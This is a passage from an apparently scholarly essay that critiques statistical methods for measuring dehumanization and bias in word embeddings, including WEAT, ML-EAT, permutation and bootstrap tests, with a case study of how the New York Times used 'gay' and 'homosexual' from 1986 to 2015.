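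"American" often doesn't refer to people. The researchers convert the text to lower case before training, so American Airlines and the American League contribute to the same vector as American citizens. Some of the distance between "American" and the disgust words may come from text about airlines rather than people.

Mendelsohn and colleagues rejected "heterosexual", the obvious comparison term, and "straight" because these words occurred only in discussions of LGBTQ people. Writers rarely mention that someone is heterosexual unless the contrast matters. Forms of "heterosexual" were so often among the nearest words to the LGBTQ labels, in every year, that the researchers filtered them out of their lists.

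That is a drawback for a label meant to represent an independent group, but it would also have made the comparison informative. Two words with very similar vectors must have similar cosines with any third vector, so "heterosexual" would probably have come out fairly close to "moral disgust" too. Because hardly anyone would conclude that the *New York Times* dehumanizes heterosexuals, a high score for "heterosexual" would have given a rough idea of how much closeness the subject of sexuality produces by itself. The study's comparison of "gay" with "homosexual" removes part of the problem, since both labels concern sexual orientation.

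Other words on the list cause problems for other groups. Reports about migrants seldom discuss adultery, but reports from overcrowded camps mention dirt and disease, including those that blame the authorities for both.

In some studies the overlap is more direct, because a group label is itself on the list of concept words. Baes and colleagues included "slut" among the stems for their disgust list, and both "slut" and "sluts" are among their 60 labels for women. This overlap raises the women's disgust score a little. The effect is probably small, since only two of the 60 labels are involved and the disgust list has 46 words, and the study found no reliable difference in disgust between women and men. Other dictionaries could cause the same problem. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* gives "immigrant" as an example of an authority word in the eMFD, another moral dictionary,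 so a researcher using the eMFD to study attitudes to immigrants would have to remove that word first.

### Which words name the group

"Gay" and "gays" have separate vectors because they are different word forms. Mendelsohn and colleagues merge them into a single vector, again weighting each by its frequency. If "gay" occurs 9,000 times and "gays" 1,000 times, "gays" gets a tenth of the weight.

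This gives one score per label and uses all the data, but the two forms may not express the same attitude. The researchers cite linguistic work suggesting that an adjective names one attribute of a person, while a noun assigns the person to a category and the stereotypes attached to it. "Gays" might therefore lie closer to disgust words than "gay" does, and the merged vector would mostly hide the difference. The adjective also often describes things other than people, as in "gay marriage" or "gay rights".

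Mendelsohn and colleagues also built one vector for LGBTQ people as a whole, from more than twenty terms and their variants. They left out "queer" and "trans" because other senses of these words were more common in the earlier years, so a change in a word's meaning could have looked like a change in attitudes toward a group. As a result, the study provides little information about people who prefer those labels, and the researchers acknowledge that emphasizing "gay" and "homosexual" may contribute to the erasure of others. Terms were also weighted by frequency, and by the 2010s "gay" was so much more common than most of the other terms that the combined vector must have resembled the one for "gay".

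Outsiders don't know the vocabulary of incel forums, so Baes and colleagues started with 32 terms for women supplied by an expert on these communities. Many were invented insults, such as "foid" and "roastie". They then added ordinary words and dropped terms that were rare or ambiguous. "Toilet" and "hole", for example, are insults for women on these forums but are also used there in their ordinary meanings. The final lists have 60 labels for women and 39 for men, ranging from "she" and "mother" to slurs.

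Slurs are hostile by definition, while "she" can appear in any sentence about a woman, so a few slurs could produce the result for a list that contains both. To check this, the researchers repeated one of their analyses, which compared how pleasant the words around women's and men's labels were, leaving out a different term each time. The difference between the two groups stayed between 0.008 and 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 and never changed direction, even without the most charged slurs. This is reassuring about the choice of labels, but the analysis measured negative evaluation, not disgust or association with animal words.

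### Vermin and other animals

The vermin list in the *New York Times* study consists of "vermin", "rodent(s)", "rat(s)", "mice", "cockroaches", "termite(s)", "bedbug(s)" and "fleas". Mendelsohn and colleagues left out the singulars "mouse" and "flea" because their other senses, as in "computer mouse" and "flea market", were more frequent.

They hoped to detect subtle uses of the vermin metaphor, since they didn't expect the newspaper to call anyone a rat. These included verbs that suit vermin better than people. For example, writing that a group "scurried" rather than "hurried" across a border implicitly compares its members to vermin.

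The remaining words also appear in more than one kind of context. In newspapers, "mice" often means laboratory mice, which are not vermin. If "mice" is one of the most frequent words on the list, weighting pulls the vermin vector toward medical research, and a group that often appears in medical news might move closer to "vermin" for that reason. The researchers removed "mouse" because it has other senses, but that doesn't solve this problem, because "mice" keeps its literal meaning in articles about laboratory research.

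Baes and colleagues replaced the vermin list with a much wider one, drawn from Wikipedia's list of animal names. They had good reason to, since vermin comparisons are only a small part of the abuse in these communities. They cite a study of a Spanish forum whose members called women seals, whales and vixens, words a vermin list would miss. But a general list also includes animals such as lions and eagles, which people use as compliments. It also combines animals that people fear with animals that they find dirty, although anger and disgust seem to lead to dehumanization by different routes. Closeness to the wide list is evidence of an association with animals in general, but showing that the association is degrading requires further evidence.

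### How much the choice of words matters

Researchers often take their word lists from earlier work, as the dehumanization studies do with a dictionary made for counting words. In *Bad Seeds* (2021), Maria Antoniak and David Mimno collected the lists from earlier bias studies and examined them on three English-language corpora. They found that a list can contain social stereotypes and linguistic quirks that alter the result. They also found that researchers often reuse lists outside the setting they were first made for, and they urged researchers to document and test lists before relying on them.

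*Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) reports a more optimistic result. Rozado tested seven ready-made embedding models for many kinds of bias. For each comparison, he chose words for two opposite groups, such as women and men, and drew a line between their vectors, much as Kozlowski and colleagues drew a line from "poor" to "rich". He then took 3,623 words labeled positive or negative in an older dictionary and checked whether the positive ones fell toward one end.

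To test how much the results depended on the words that defined the groups, Rozado removed 25%, 50% or 75% of those words at random and repeated the analysis, 500 times for each percentage. Removing 25% left the average results almost unchanged. Larger cuts often made the effects smaller but rarely reversed them. Rozado's explanation is that words such as "beautiful", "handsome" and "pretty" have similar vectors, so adding or removing one of them barely changes the direction of their sum.

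These findings are compatible, because random removal is a mild test. It roughly preserves the mix of words in a list, so if a third of the words concern disease, about a third of the remaining words will too. It can't show how the results would differ if the researcher had started from a different list. Rozado also averaged over all seven models and all 500 repetitions, which can hide reversals in single runs. He removed words that define groups, but many dehumanization scores use only one or two forms of a single label, which leaves almost nothing to remove.

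His explanation also depends on the words being similar, which is plausible for "beautiful" and "pretty" but much less so for "disease", "sin" and "adultery". Weighting adds to the problem because some words then count far more than others. In the invented example at the start of this section, deleting "pervert" would change almost nothing, while deleting "disease" would leave "sick" with 70% of the weight.

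Rozado's study also shows that the choice of words to stand for good and bad can matter a great deal. He repeated his analysis with 16 further lists of positive and negative words, and the results mostly agreed, with an average correlation of 0.84. But the list from the Word Embedding Association Test, which has only 50 words, sometimes gave different results. It showed no difference between women and men where the other lists tended to favour women, and it suggested a bias against religious faith where most of the others suggested a mild bias against its absence. Even the dictionary of 3,623 words missed a slight negative association with common nouns for African Americans that many of the other lists picked up.

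Sexual orientation was one of the cases where Rozado found no consistent result. Some of the seven models showed no association with positive or negative words, and others showed associations in opposite directions. He measured general pleasantness, not disgust, so this doesn't contradict the *New York Times* study, but it does mean that a finding about "gay" from one corpus and one word list needs checking against others.

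The most useful check on the purity list would be to remove words by subject instead of at random. A researcher could score each label separately against the words for disgust, disease, religion and sexual conduct. If "homosexual" were close only to the sexual words, its high score would probably reflect what the articles were about. If it were also close to "filthy" and "repulsive", the evidence that the label is associated with disgust would be much stronger.

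## Significance tests and effect sizes

Suppose "migrant" scores 0.25 on moral disgust in a newspaper's archive and "resident" scores 0.20. The gap might reflect how the newspaper writes about migrants, or it might be due to chance in which labels the researcher chose, which articles the archive contains, or which random numbers were used to start the training. A significance test estimates how often one particular kind of chance variation would produce a gap at least that large, so it matters which kind a study tested.

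The best-known test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). *A systematic review of bias detection methods for non-English word embeddings* (Puttick, Ikae and colleagues, 2025) covers 32 studies, all but a few of which used methods derived from WEAT or from one of two other papers.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are much quicker when they have to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists take the speed as a sign that the paired ideas are linked in the mind. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity.

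The test needs four word lists. X and Y are lists of target words of equal length, such as flowers and insects. A and B are lists of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. The association of a single target word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

The test statistic compares the two target lists:

S = sum of s(x) over X − sum of s(y) over Y

The effect size is

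d = [average of s(x) over X − average of s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y together

In the following invented example, A contains disgust words and B contains pleasant ones.

| Label | Target list | Average cosine with A | Average cosine with B | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| migrant | X | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| refugee | X | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| resident | Y | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
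| citizen | Y | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

S is (0.20 + 0.12) − (−0.04 − 0.08) = 0.44. The two lists average 0.16 and −0.06, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.1145, so d is 0.22 / 0.1145 = 1.92. The largest possible d is 2, which requires all the words within each list to have the same s.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to vectors that a program called GloVe had learned from 840 billion words of web text. Like word2vec, GloVe produces static embeddings. The table compares some of the effect sizes the researchers found with those from the original experiments on people.

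| Target lists | Attribute lists | People | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American names, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
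| Science, arts | Male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

All the associations in the text ran in the same direction as those in people, and the researchers also found large effects in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rule out comparing the sizes of the effects in text and in people, because the "subjects" in their test are "words, not people". The fourth row therefore does not show that web text is more sexist than people are. Their effect size measures how cleanly two lists of words separate, and nobody knows how that relates to how strongly a person associates women with family.

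### What the permutation test can detect

WEAT gets its p-value from a permutation test. The program pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and calculates S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the observed one. Four labels allow six splits:

| Labels on the first list | S |
|---|---|
| migrant, refugee (observed) | 0.44 |
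| migrant, resident | 0.12 |
| migrant, citizen | 0.04 |
| refugee, resident | −0.04 |
| refugee, citizen | −0.12 |
| resident, citizen | −0.44 |

The observed split has the highest S of all, yet p is 1/6, or 0.17. No data could give a lower value with two labels against two. (Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' formula counts only splits with a strictly larger S, which would make p zero here. Statisticians normally count the observed split too.)

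| Labels on each list | Possible splits | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00008 |

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, say that a list needs at least eight words to represent a concept. Dehumanization studies often compare only one label with another, such as "gay" with "American", and the permutation test is useless for these comparisons.

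A researcher could lengthen the lists by adding the plurals "migrants", "refugees", "residents" and "citizens". The example would then have four labels on each list, and p could fall to 0.014. But the plurals would add little new evidence about the newspaper, because "migrant" and "migrants" normally have similar vectors, and the test still treats each word form as separate evidence.

The significance test also treats the word vectors as fixed. A small p-value means that the labels on one list score consistently higher than those on the other in this particular model, but a model trained on slightly different articles might not give the same result. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe variation between the many people who wrote the text.

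The result also doesn't reflect the absolute size of the association. If every s in the example were a tenth as large, d would still be 1.92, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and p would still be 1/6.

Another objection concerns the averages in s(w). In the flower test, each s(w) combines 25 cosines with pleasant words and 25 with unpleasant words, and these may vary a great deal. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes WEAT for using these averages, because the calculation then ignores the variation between individual cosines. Its alternative uses the individual cosines, and the resulting intervals were fairly wide. The differences between words stereotypically associated with a group and neutral words were not very large.

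### How a relative score hides its cause

If every s in the example rose by 0.3, all four labels would be closer to the disgust words than to the pleasant ones, but S, d and p would not change, because subtracting one list from the other cancels the increase. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves more generally that WEAT is not sensitive to "skew", a leaning that both target lists share.

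A group can look close to disgust because the comparison group is unusually far from it. Suppose that in embeddings trained on one newspaper, "migrant" has a cosine of 0.20 with moral disgust and "resident" has one of 0.05, a difference of 0.15. If the newspaper starts to use "resident" mostly in its property pages, the cosine for "resident" might drop to −0.05 while the cosine for "migrant" stays the same. The difference would grow to 0.25, and a researcher who sees only the difference might report that the newspaper has become more hostile to migrants.

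Wolfe and colleagues designed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to make such cases visible. It reports results at three levels:

- Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT effect size.
- Level 2 is a separate effect size for each target list. It measures how much closer that list is to A than to B, divided by the standard deviation across the attribute words. The permutation test at this level shuffles the attribute words, not the targets.
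- Level 3 gives the average cosine, with its standard deviation, for each of the four pairings of a target list with an attribute list.

Wolfe and colleagues reanalysed the ten original WEAT comparisons. The table shows five of them and marks statistically significant effects with asterisks. At level 2, a positive value means that a list is closer to A, and a negative value means that it is closer to B.

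| Targets (X / Y) and attributes (A / B) | Level 1 | Level 2, X | Level 2, Y | X with A, B | Y with A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.50* | 0.60* | −0.69* | 0.10, 0.06 | 0.08, 0.13 |
| Young names / old names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.21* | 1.09* | 0.94* | 0.20, 0.11 | 0.07, 0.02 |
| European American names / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40* | 0.46 | −0.31 | 0.12, 0.09 | −0.01, 0.00 |
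| Male names / female names, career / family | 1.81* | 0.31 | −1.39* | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.09, 0.23 |
| Mathematics / arts, male / female | 1.05* | 0.38 | −0.33 | 0.10, 0.09 | 0.23, 0.24 |

All five have large, significant effects at level 1, but these come from different patterns in the cosines. Flowers are closer to pleasant words and insects to unpleasant ones, as most readers would assume from the effect size. Names typical of old people also lean toward pleasant words, only a little less than young names do. African American names have cosines of about zero with both attribute lists, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to the names' rarity in the training text. The whole difference between mathematics and the arts comes from gaps of 0.01 in the average cosines.

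The target lists leaned significantly in opposite directions in only two of the ten comparisons, flowers versus insects and instruments versus weapons, and in none of the comparisons between groups of people.

Changes over time can mislead in the same way. Wolfe and colleagues ran the mathematics and arts comparison on vectors trained on English books from each decade between the 1810s and the 1990s. The level 1 effect fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s. At level 2, the arts were significantly associated with women in every decade from the 1810s to the 1930s, but neither mathematics nor the arts had a significant association with either gender in the 1990s. The rise in the level 1 effect therefore does not show that an old stereotype returned.

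Level 3 can also show that cosine similarity works poorly in a given model. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, pictures of thin and heavy people had average cosines between 0.14 and 0.16 with both pleasant and unpleasant words, yet the WEAT effect size was 1.58. Such narrow ranges can arise when all the vectors in a model point in roughly the same direction, a problem researchers sometimes treat with a correction called whitening.

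Still, relative scores are useful because cosines have no natural zero, and even unrelated words can have positive ones. If young and old names both lean toward pleasant words, first names in general may do so, and then only the difference between them is informative. Level 2 also requires a second attribute list, which a study that measures only disgust doesn't have, though the virtue words for purity would be an obvious choice. The simplest solution is to report each label's own score alongside the difference, so that readers can see which label moved. Mendelsohn and colleagues show separate scores in this way when they plot "gay", "homosexual" and "American".

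### Tests on yearly scores

Since a permutation test can't compare one label with another, Mendelsohn and colleagues used the 30 years of the *New York Times* as their observations. For each year, they had a cosine distance from moral disgust for every label. They then compared labels with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. (The Slovene studies compare corpora with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores have the same distribution.)

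The signed-rank test ranks the 30 yearly differences between two labels by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the labels did not really differ, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and this sum would usually be close to half the sum of all the ranks. The probability that all 30 differences have the same sign would then be 2 × (1/2)³⁰, or about 2 in a billion.

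That p-value does not depend on the size of the differences. If "homosexual" were closer to moral disgust than "gay" every year, p would be 2 in a billion whether the gap was 0.3 or 0.0003. Mendelsohn and colleagues report p < 0.0001 for this comparison and for those between "American" and the LGBTQ labels. These values show that the ordering of the labels was consistent. To judge whether the gap matters, one has to look at the distances themselves.

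The calculation also assumes that the 30 years are independent, but reporters, editors, style rules and many news stories stay in place for years. The yearly models also share their starting vectors, so a chance feature of those vectors could affect all 30 scores. If the 30 years amounted to only five independent periods of six years, the probability that all the differences would have the same sign by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

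Some influences shift the results in the same direction every year. For example, the vector for "American" also reflects the word's use in "American Airlines", in both 1986 and 2015. This could partly explain a consistent gap between "gay" and "American", and adding more years would make p smaller without removing the problem.

To test for change over time, Mendelsohn and colleagues fit a straight line:

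score = α + β × year + error

A significant β means that the score tends to rise or fall over time. This test, too, assumes independent errors. If each year's error has a correlation of r with the previous year's, n years contain roughly as much information about an average as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent years, and the loss for a trend is similar. With r at 0.5, 30 years contain about as much information as 10 independent ones. An ordinary regression ignores this correlation and makes β look more certain than it is.

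A significant trend can also be tiny. Mendelsohn and colleagues give an example from a different measure, which uses verbs to estimate how favourably a writer views a group. The scores for "gay" and "American" both rose significantly, but the slope for "gay" was ten times as steep.

Over the 30 years, "gay" moved significantly away from moral disgust (p < 0.0001), while "homosexual" showed no significant change (p = 0.54). These results don't by themselves establish that the two trends differ, since the trend for "homosexual" could simply be noisier. A direct test would fit a line to the yearly difference between the labels.

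### Training runs

Mendelsohn and colleagues trained ten models for each year, averaged their scores and drew 95% confidence bands around the averages. Some evidence supports treating the runs as ordinary random measurements. In *Word Embeddings* (2020), the cosines of word pairs over 128 training runs were normally distributed for most languages and methods.

The bands reflect only the randomness of training, so a researcher can make them as narrow as they like by training more models. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a thousand models per year would give bands about a tenth as wide as ten models do, even with the same newspaper articles. If the bands of two labels don't overlap, retraining the models on the same text would probably put the labels in the same order.

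The table summarizes what the different tests cover.

| What varies | Example | What a small p or a narrow interval supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | WEAT | Labels on one list consistently score higher in this model | Other articles and training runs |
| Years | Signed-rank test | One label scores higher in most years | Influences that persist from year to year |
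| Training runs | Ten models per year | Retraining on the same articles would give a similar score | Other articles and word lists |
| Articles | Bootstrap samples | A similar set of articles would give a similar score | Other newspapers and word lists |

### Resampling the articles

Even when an archive contains everything a newspaper published in 30 years, it makes sense to treat the articles as a sample. A researcher who wants to describe the newspaper's habits needs to know whether the score would be similar if a few stories had never happened. Antoniak and Mimno recommend taking bootstrap samples of the articles, which tests this fairly directly.

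In the method Kozlowski and colleagues describe, a researcher draws 20 bootstrap samples, trains a model on each and calculates the score. The second-lowest and second-highest scores are the ends of a 90% confidence interval. A 95% interval requires 40 samples. Words that are rare, or that appear in very different contexts, have wide intervals because their vectors vary a lot between samples.

The best way to compare two labels is to calculate the difference between them within each sample, because the same articles affect both. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since 40 samples for each of 30 years would mean training 1,200 models.

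In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno and Manning (2024) avoid retraining by deriving a formula for the approximate variance of each word's GloVe vector. The variance reflects how sparse the data for that word are, and researchers can use it to test whether two similarities differ or whether a corpus has a given bias. The formula applies only to GloVe, so a study that uses word2vec would have to switch programs.

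### Counting co-occurrences

Another option is to give up the vectors and count. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, measure bias as a difference between two values of pointwise mutual information. For group labels A, comparison labels B and concept words C, it simplifies to

PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [ P(C | A) / P(C | B) ]

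P(C | A) is the probability that a word near one of the labels in A is a concept word. If the concept words are rare, the standard error is approximately

√(1/f₁ + 1/f₂)

where f₁ is the number of times concept words appear near A and f₂ is the number of times they appear near B. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

In the invented example below, "migrant" and "resident" have equally many context words in total.

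| Disgust words near "migrant" | Disgust words near "resident" | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 2 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 to 8.0 |

Disgust words are twice as common near "migrant" in both rows, but the difference is statistically significant only in the row with larger counts. The ratio is easy to interpret, unlike a cosine. For example, Valentini and colleagues found that "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones in English Wikipedia.

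They also checked how well the measure and embeddings each matched US statistics on the share of women in various occupations. The correlations were 0.69 for co-occurrence counts and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. But with eight female and eight male words, the permutation test on skip-gram vectors found a significant bias for only two occupations. The count-based test found a significant bias for most of them.

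Valentini and colleagues conclude that permutation tests lack power when the word lists are short. That seems right, but the test based on counts may overstate significance. It treats every co-occurrence as independent, although a single column might use "disgusting" near "migrants" five times. Resampling whole articles would also correct for this.

A more basic drawback of counting for dehumanization research is that it captures only direct co-occurrence, whereas researchers use embeddings to find associations that a newspaper never states outright. Valentini and colleagues suggest using longer lists with more synonyms to compensate for sparse data. Counts are probably most useful as a check on embedding results. If a label's vector scores high on disgust but disgust words are no more common near the label than near other labels, the association must come from indirect links, which need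 more explanation.

### How consistent the scores are

Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives consistent results under conditions that shouldn't matter. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) applied this idea to word embeddings in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained 32 skip-gram models and 32 GloVe models on each of three sets of texts: two Reddit forums and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The models within each group of 32 differed only in their random seeds. They then scored words for gender bias using 23 word pairs such as "father" and "mother".

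Consistency across seeds was mostly good, with most words scoring above 0.6 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Rare words were less consistent. In one set of models, 0.1% of words in the full vocabulary had a reliability below 0.5, about ten times the share among the 10,000 most common English words. These corpora had between 137 million and 527 million words, so the results may be too optimistic for a single newspaper. The study also did not resample documents.

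Du and colleagues also checked whether the bias scores of the words on a list rise and fall together. For most of the lists they examined, the scores did so well enough to suggest that the words measured the same thing, but the result depended on the corpus. The list for mathematics was consistent on a forum about science but not on one about history. The same check would suit the purity list, which mixes disease, religion and sex. If the cosines of "disease" and "sin" don't rise and fall together from one group label to the next, their average is hard to interpret.

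Du and colleagues tested three formulas for turning vectors into a bias score, and these agreed much less well. One was the difference between two cosines, and another counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours leaned male or female. For most words, the formulas gave inconsistent results across the 23 pairs, although their overall scores correlated at 0.84 or more. The choice between skip-gram and GloVe explained 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed, while corpus choice explained about 3%.

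A reliable score can still be invalid. If a label scores high on disgust because of news about an epidemic, every training run will reproduce the score, even though it doesn't measure revulsion.

In *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) tried to make WEAT more consistent. Their version, SD-WEAT, pools the two attribute lists, draws four words at random, splits them into two pairs and calculates the usual effect size. It repeats this 100 times and uses the standard deviation of the effect sizes as the bias score. It tests significance by comparing this score with scores from attribute words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

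Across the ten original comparisons, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.79. Gray and colleagues trained nine models with each of several embedding methods, and the new scores varied less across each set of nine than the old ones did. Eight of the ten comparisons remained significant in the GloVe vectors. The comparisons of mathematics with the arts (p rose from 0.02 to more than 0.99) and science with the arts (p rose from 0.005 to 0.28) did not.

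The greater stability is unsurprising because each score summarizes 100 effect sizes. However, a standard deviation is never negative, so SD-WEAT can show that two groups differ in how they relate to a set of words but not which group is closer to which words. A study of dehumanization would still need another measure to find which group the newspaper associates with disgust.

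## "Gay" and "homosexual" in the New York Times, 1986 to 2015

Mendelsohn and colleagues examined whether the *New York Times* wrote about LGBTQ people in less dehumanizing ways over time. They expected this change because Americans had become more accepting. In 1986, only 32% told Gallup that gay or lesbian relations between consenting adults should be legal, and by 2019, 73% did. The researchers also expected "homosexual" to have more dehumanizing associations than "gay", since many gay and lesbian people find the word outdated and derogatory. The choice of word seems to affect other readers too. In a 2012 survey, respondents who read about "homosexual rights" were less supportive than those who read about "gay and lesbian rights", mainly because of people who are especially sensitive to differences between groups.

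The results matched both expectations fairly well. Over the thirty years, "gay" became less associated with words for disgust and vermin, while the association for "homosexual" stayed roughly the same. The second finding is harder to interpret because the newspaper kept changing its rules on when reporters could use each word.

### The corpus

The articles run from January 1986 to December 2015 and come from all sections of the newspaper. The researchers trained the word vectors on all of them, including theatre reviews and sports reports. For the measures that work on individual passages, they extracted the paragraphs that contain an LGBTQ term and dropped sections such as "Arts" and "Movies". This left 93,977 paragraphs with 7.36 million words. The yearly count rose from 1,144 paragraphs in 1986 to 5,924 in 2012.

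The supplement to the study gives the total number of uses of each label, counting plurals and spelling variants together:

| Label | Uses, 1986–2015 |
|---|---|
| gay | 96,977 |
| lesbian | 20,233 |
| homosexual | 16,638 |
| transgender | 6,066 |
| bisexual | 3,464 |

"Gay" makes up about two-thirds of the LGBTQ terms in the newspaper and the "transgender" forms only about 4%, so the study's results for "all LGBTQ terms" provide very little evidence of how the newspaper wrote about transgender people.

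Mendelsohn and colleagues aimed to measure the attitudes of the newspaper as an institution, not those of individual reporters. They therefore kept opinion articles, direct quotations and paraphrases in the data, reasoning that a newspaper chooses whom to quote and what to leave out. This is reasonable, but it means the scores combine endorsed and reported attitudes by design.

### Disgust and vermin

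For each year, the researchers calculated the cosine distance from each label to the concept vectors for moral disgust and for vermin. The two concepts gave nearly the same results.

| Comparison or trend | Moral disgust | Vermin |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ labels compared with "American" | Closer (p < 0.0001) | Closer (p < 0.0001) |
| "Homosexual" compared with "gay" | Closer (p < 0.0001) | Closer (p < 0.0001) |
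| "Gay", 1986–2015 | Moved away (p < 0.0001) | Moved away (p < 0.0001) |
| All LGBTQ terms, 1986–2015 | Moved away (p < 0.0001) | Moved away (p < 0.0001) |
| "Homosexual", 1986–2015 | No significant change (p = 0.54) | No significant change (p = 0.13) |
| "Homosexual" after 2000 | Moved closer (p < 0.05) | Not reported |

The p-values don't show how far the labels moved, and the study presents the distances themselves only as curves on a graph.

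The movement of "homosexual" toward disgust after 2000 is the weakest result in the table. It depends on only about fifteen yearly scores, which are not independent of each other. The researchers also ran many tests, and with enough tests a few p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance. But other measures in the study point in the same direction for this period, which makes the finding more believable than its p-value alone would.

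I am wary of counting the vermin result as independent confirmation of the disgust result. Both use the same label vectors, and the two concept vectors are probably similar because rats and cockroaches turn up in stories about dirt and disease. Explicit comparisons contribute little to the vermin result, since only three of the 93,977 paragraphs mention vermin in connection with LGBTQ people, all to criticize the comparison.

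### The changing neighbours

The researchers also listed the ten words closest to each label, after removing proper names, rare words, other LGBTQ labels and forms of "heterosexual".

| Year | Closest to "gay" | Closest to "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | homophobia, women, feminist, vigilante, vigilantism, suffrage, sexism, a.c.l.u., amen, queer | premarital, abortion, sexual, sex, promiscuity, polygamy, anal, intercourse, consenting, consensual |
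| 2000 | interracial, openly, homophobia, unwed, ordination, premarital, abortion, antigay, discrimination, marriagelike | premarital, openly, deviant, interracial, promiscuity, immoral, sexual, criminalizing, polygamy, consensual |
| 2015 | interracial, sex, couples, mormons, marriage, closeted, equality, abortion, unmarried, openly | premarital, sexual, bestiality, pedophilia, adultery, infanticide, abhorrent, sex, feticide, fornication |

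The neighbours of "gay" changed from words about activism and civil rights to words about marriage and openness. The neighbours of "homosexual" were about sex throughout, but "bestiality" and "abhorrent" replaced words such as "consenting". Mendelsohn and colleagues interpret this as pejoration, the linguists' term for a word acquiring a worse meaning.

Antoniak and Mimno showed that lists like these are unstable, and "homosexual" had become a rare word by 2015, so another training run might well replace several of its neighbours. Even so, "bestiality", "pedophilia", "adultery" and "infanticide" on the 2015 list look like things a speaker would list in order to condemn them. It seems unlikely that many *Times* reporters were writing such lists themselves in 2015. The words more plausibly came from people they quoted, though we can't confirm that from the list alone.

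### The newspaper's rules for the two words

In 1986 reporters at the *Times* were not free to choose between "gay" and "homosexual". *How a Times Reporter Eluded a Ban on the Word ‘Gay’* (Currier, 2025) reprints part of an article by David W. Dunlap, who was then a closeted young reporter at the paper. According to Dunlap, the publisher and the executive editor had banned "gay" as a synonym for "homosexual" in 1976, except in quotations and the capitalized names of organizations. He used the word as often as those exceptions allowed.

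In June 1987 Allan M. Siegal, an assistant managing editor, partly lifted the ban on "gay". In a memo, he allowed it as an adjective "in references to social or cultural patterns and political issues". Mendelsohn and colleagues report that by 2013 the newspaper had reversed its preference and was restricting "homosexual" instead.

| Period | "Gay" | "Homosexual" |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to June 1987 | Only in quotations and names of organizations | The standard word |
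| From June 1987 | Also as an adjective, for social, cultural and political subjects | Still allowed generally |
| By 2013 | The preferred word in most contexts | Only for sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases |

Other news organizations were also restricting the word "homosexual", many of them from 2006. GLAAD, which monitors how the media portray LGBTQ people, calls it an outdated clinical term and lists the Associated Press, the *Washington Post* and the *Times* as restricting its use.

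These rules could explain much of the table of neighbours. In 1986, reporters could use "gay" in the name of a campaign group but not in their own sentences about an illness or a court case, so it is not surprising that "gay" appears near "feminist" and "a.c.l.u." (the American Civil Liberties Union), and "homosexual" near "intercourse". By 2013, the newspaper had reserved "homosexual" for sexual and clinical subjects and for other people's words. Many of those people were probably hostile. Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, notes in *Fox News Still Uses “Homosexual” To Describe Gay People* that opponents of LGBT equality often use the term.

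A label's score can thus get worse because reporters stop using it in neutral sentences. Suppose a newspaper prints 300 passages of three kinds about gay people, and each kind has a fixed score for how favourable its language is. Between the two periods, the newspaper changes only the label it uses in ordinary news.

| Kind of passage | Passages | Score | Label at first | Label later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
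| Activism | 100 | 80 | gay | gay |
| Ordinary news | 100 | 50 | homosexual | gay |
| Sexual conduct and hostile quotations | 100 | 20 | homosexual | homosexual |

The average score falls by 15 points for both labels, from 80 to 65 for "gay" and from 35 to 20 for "homosexual". But the average over all 300 passages is 50 in both periods, and the newspaper treats gay people exactly as it did before.

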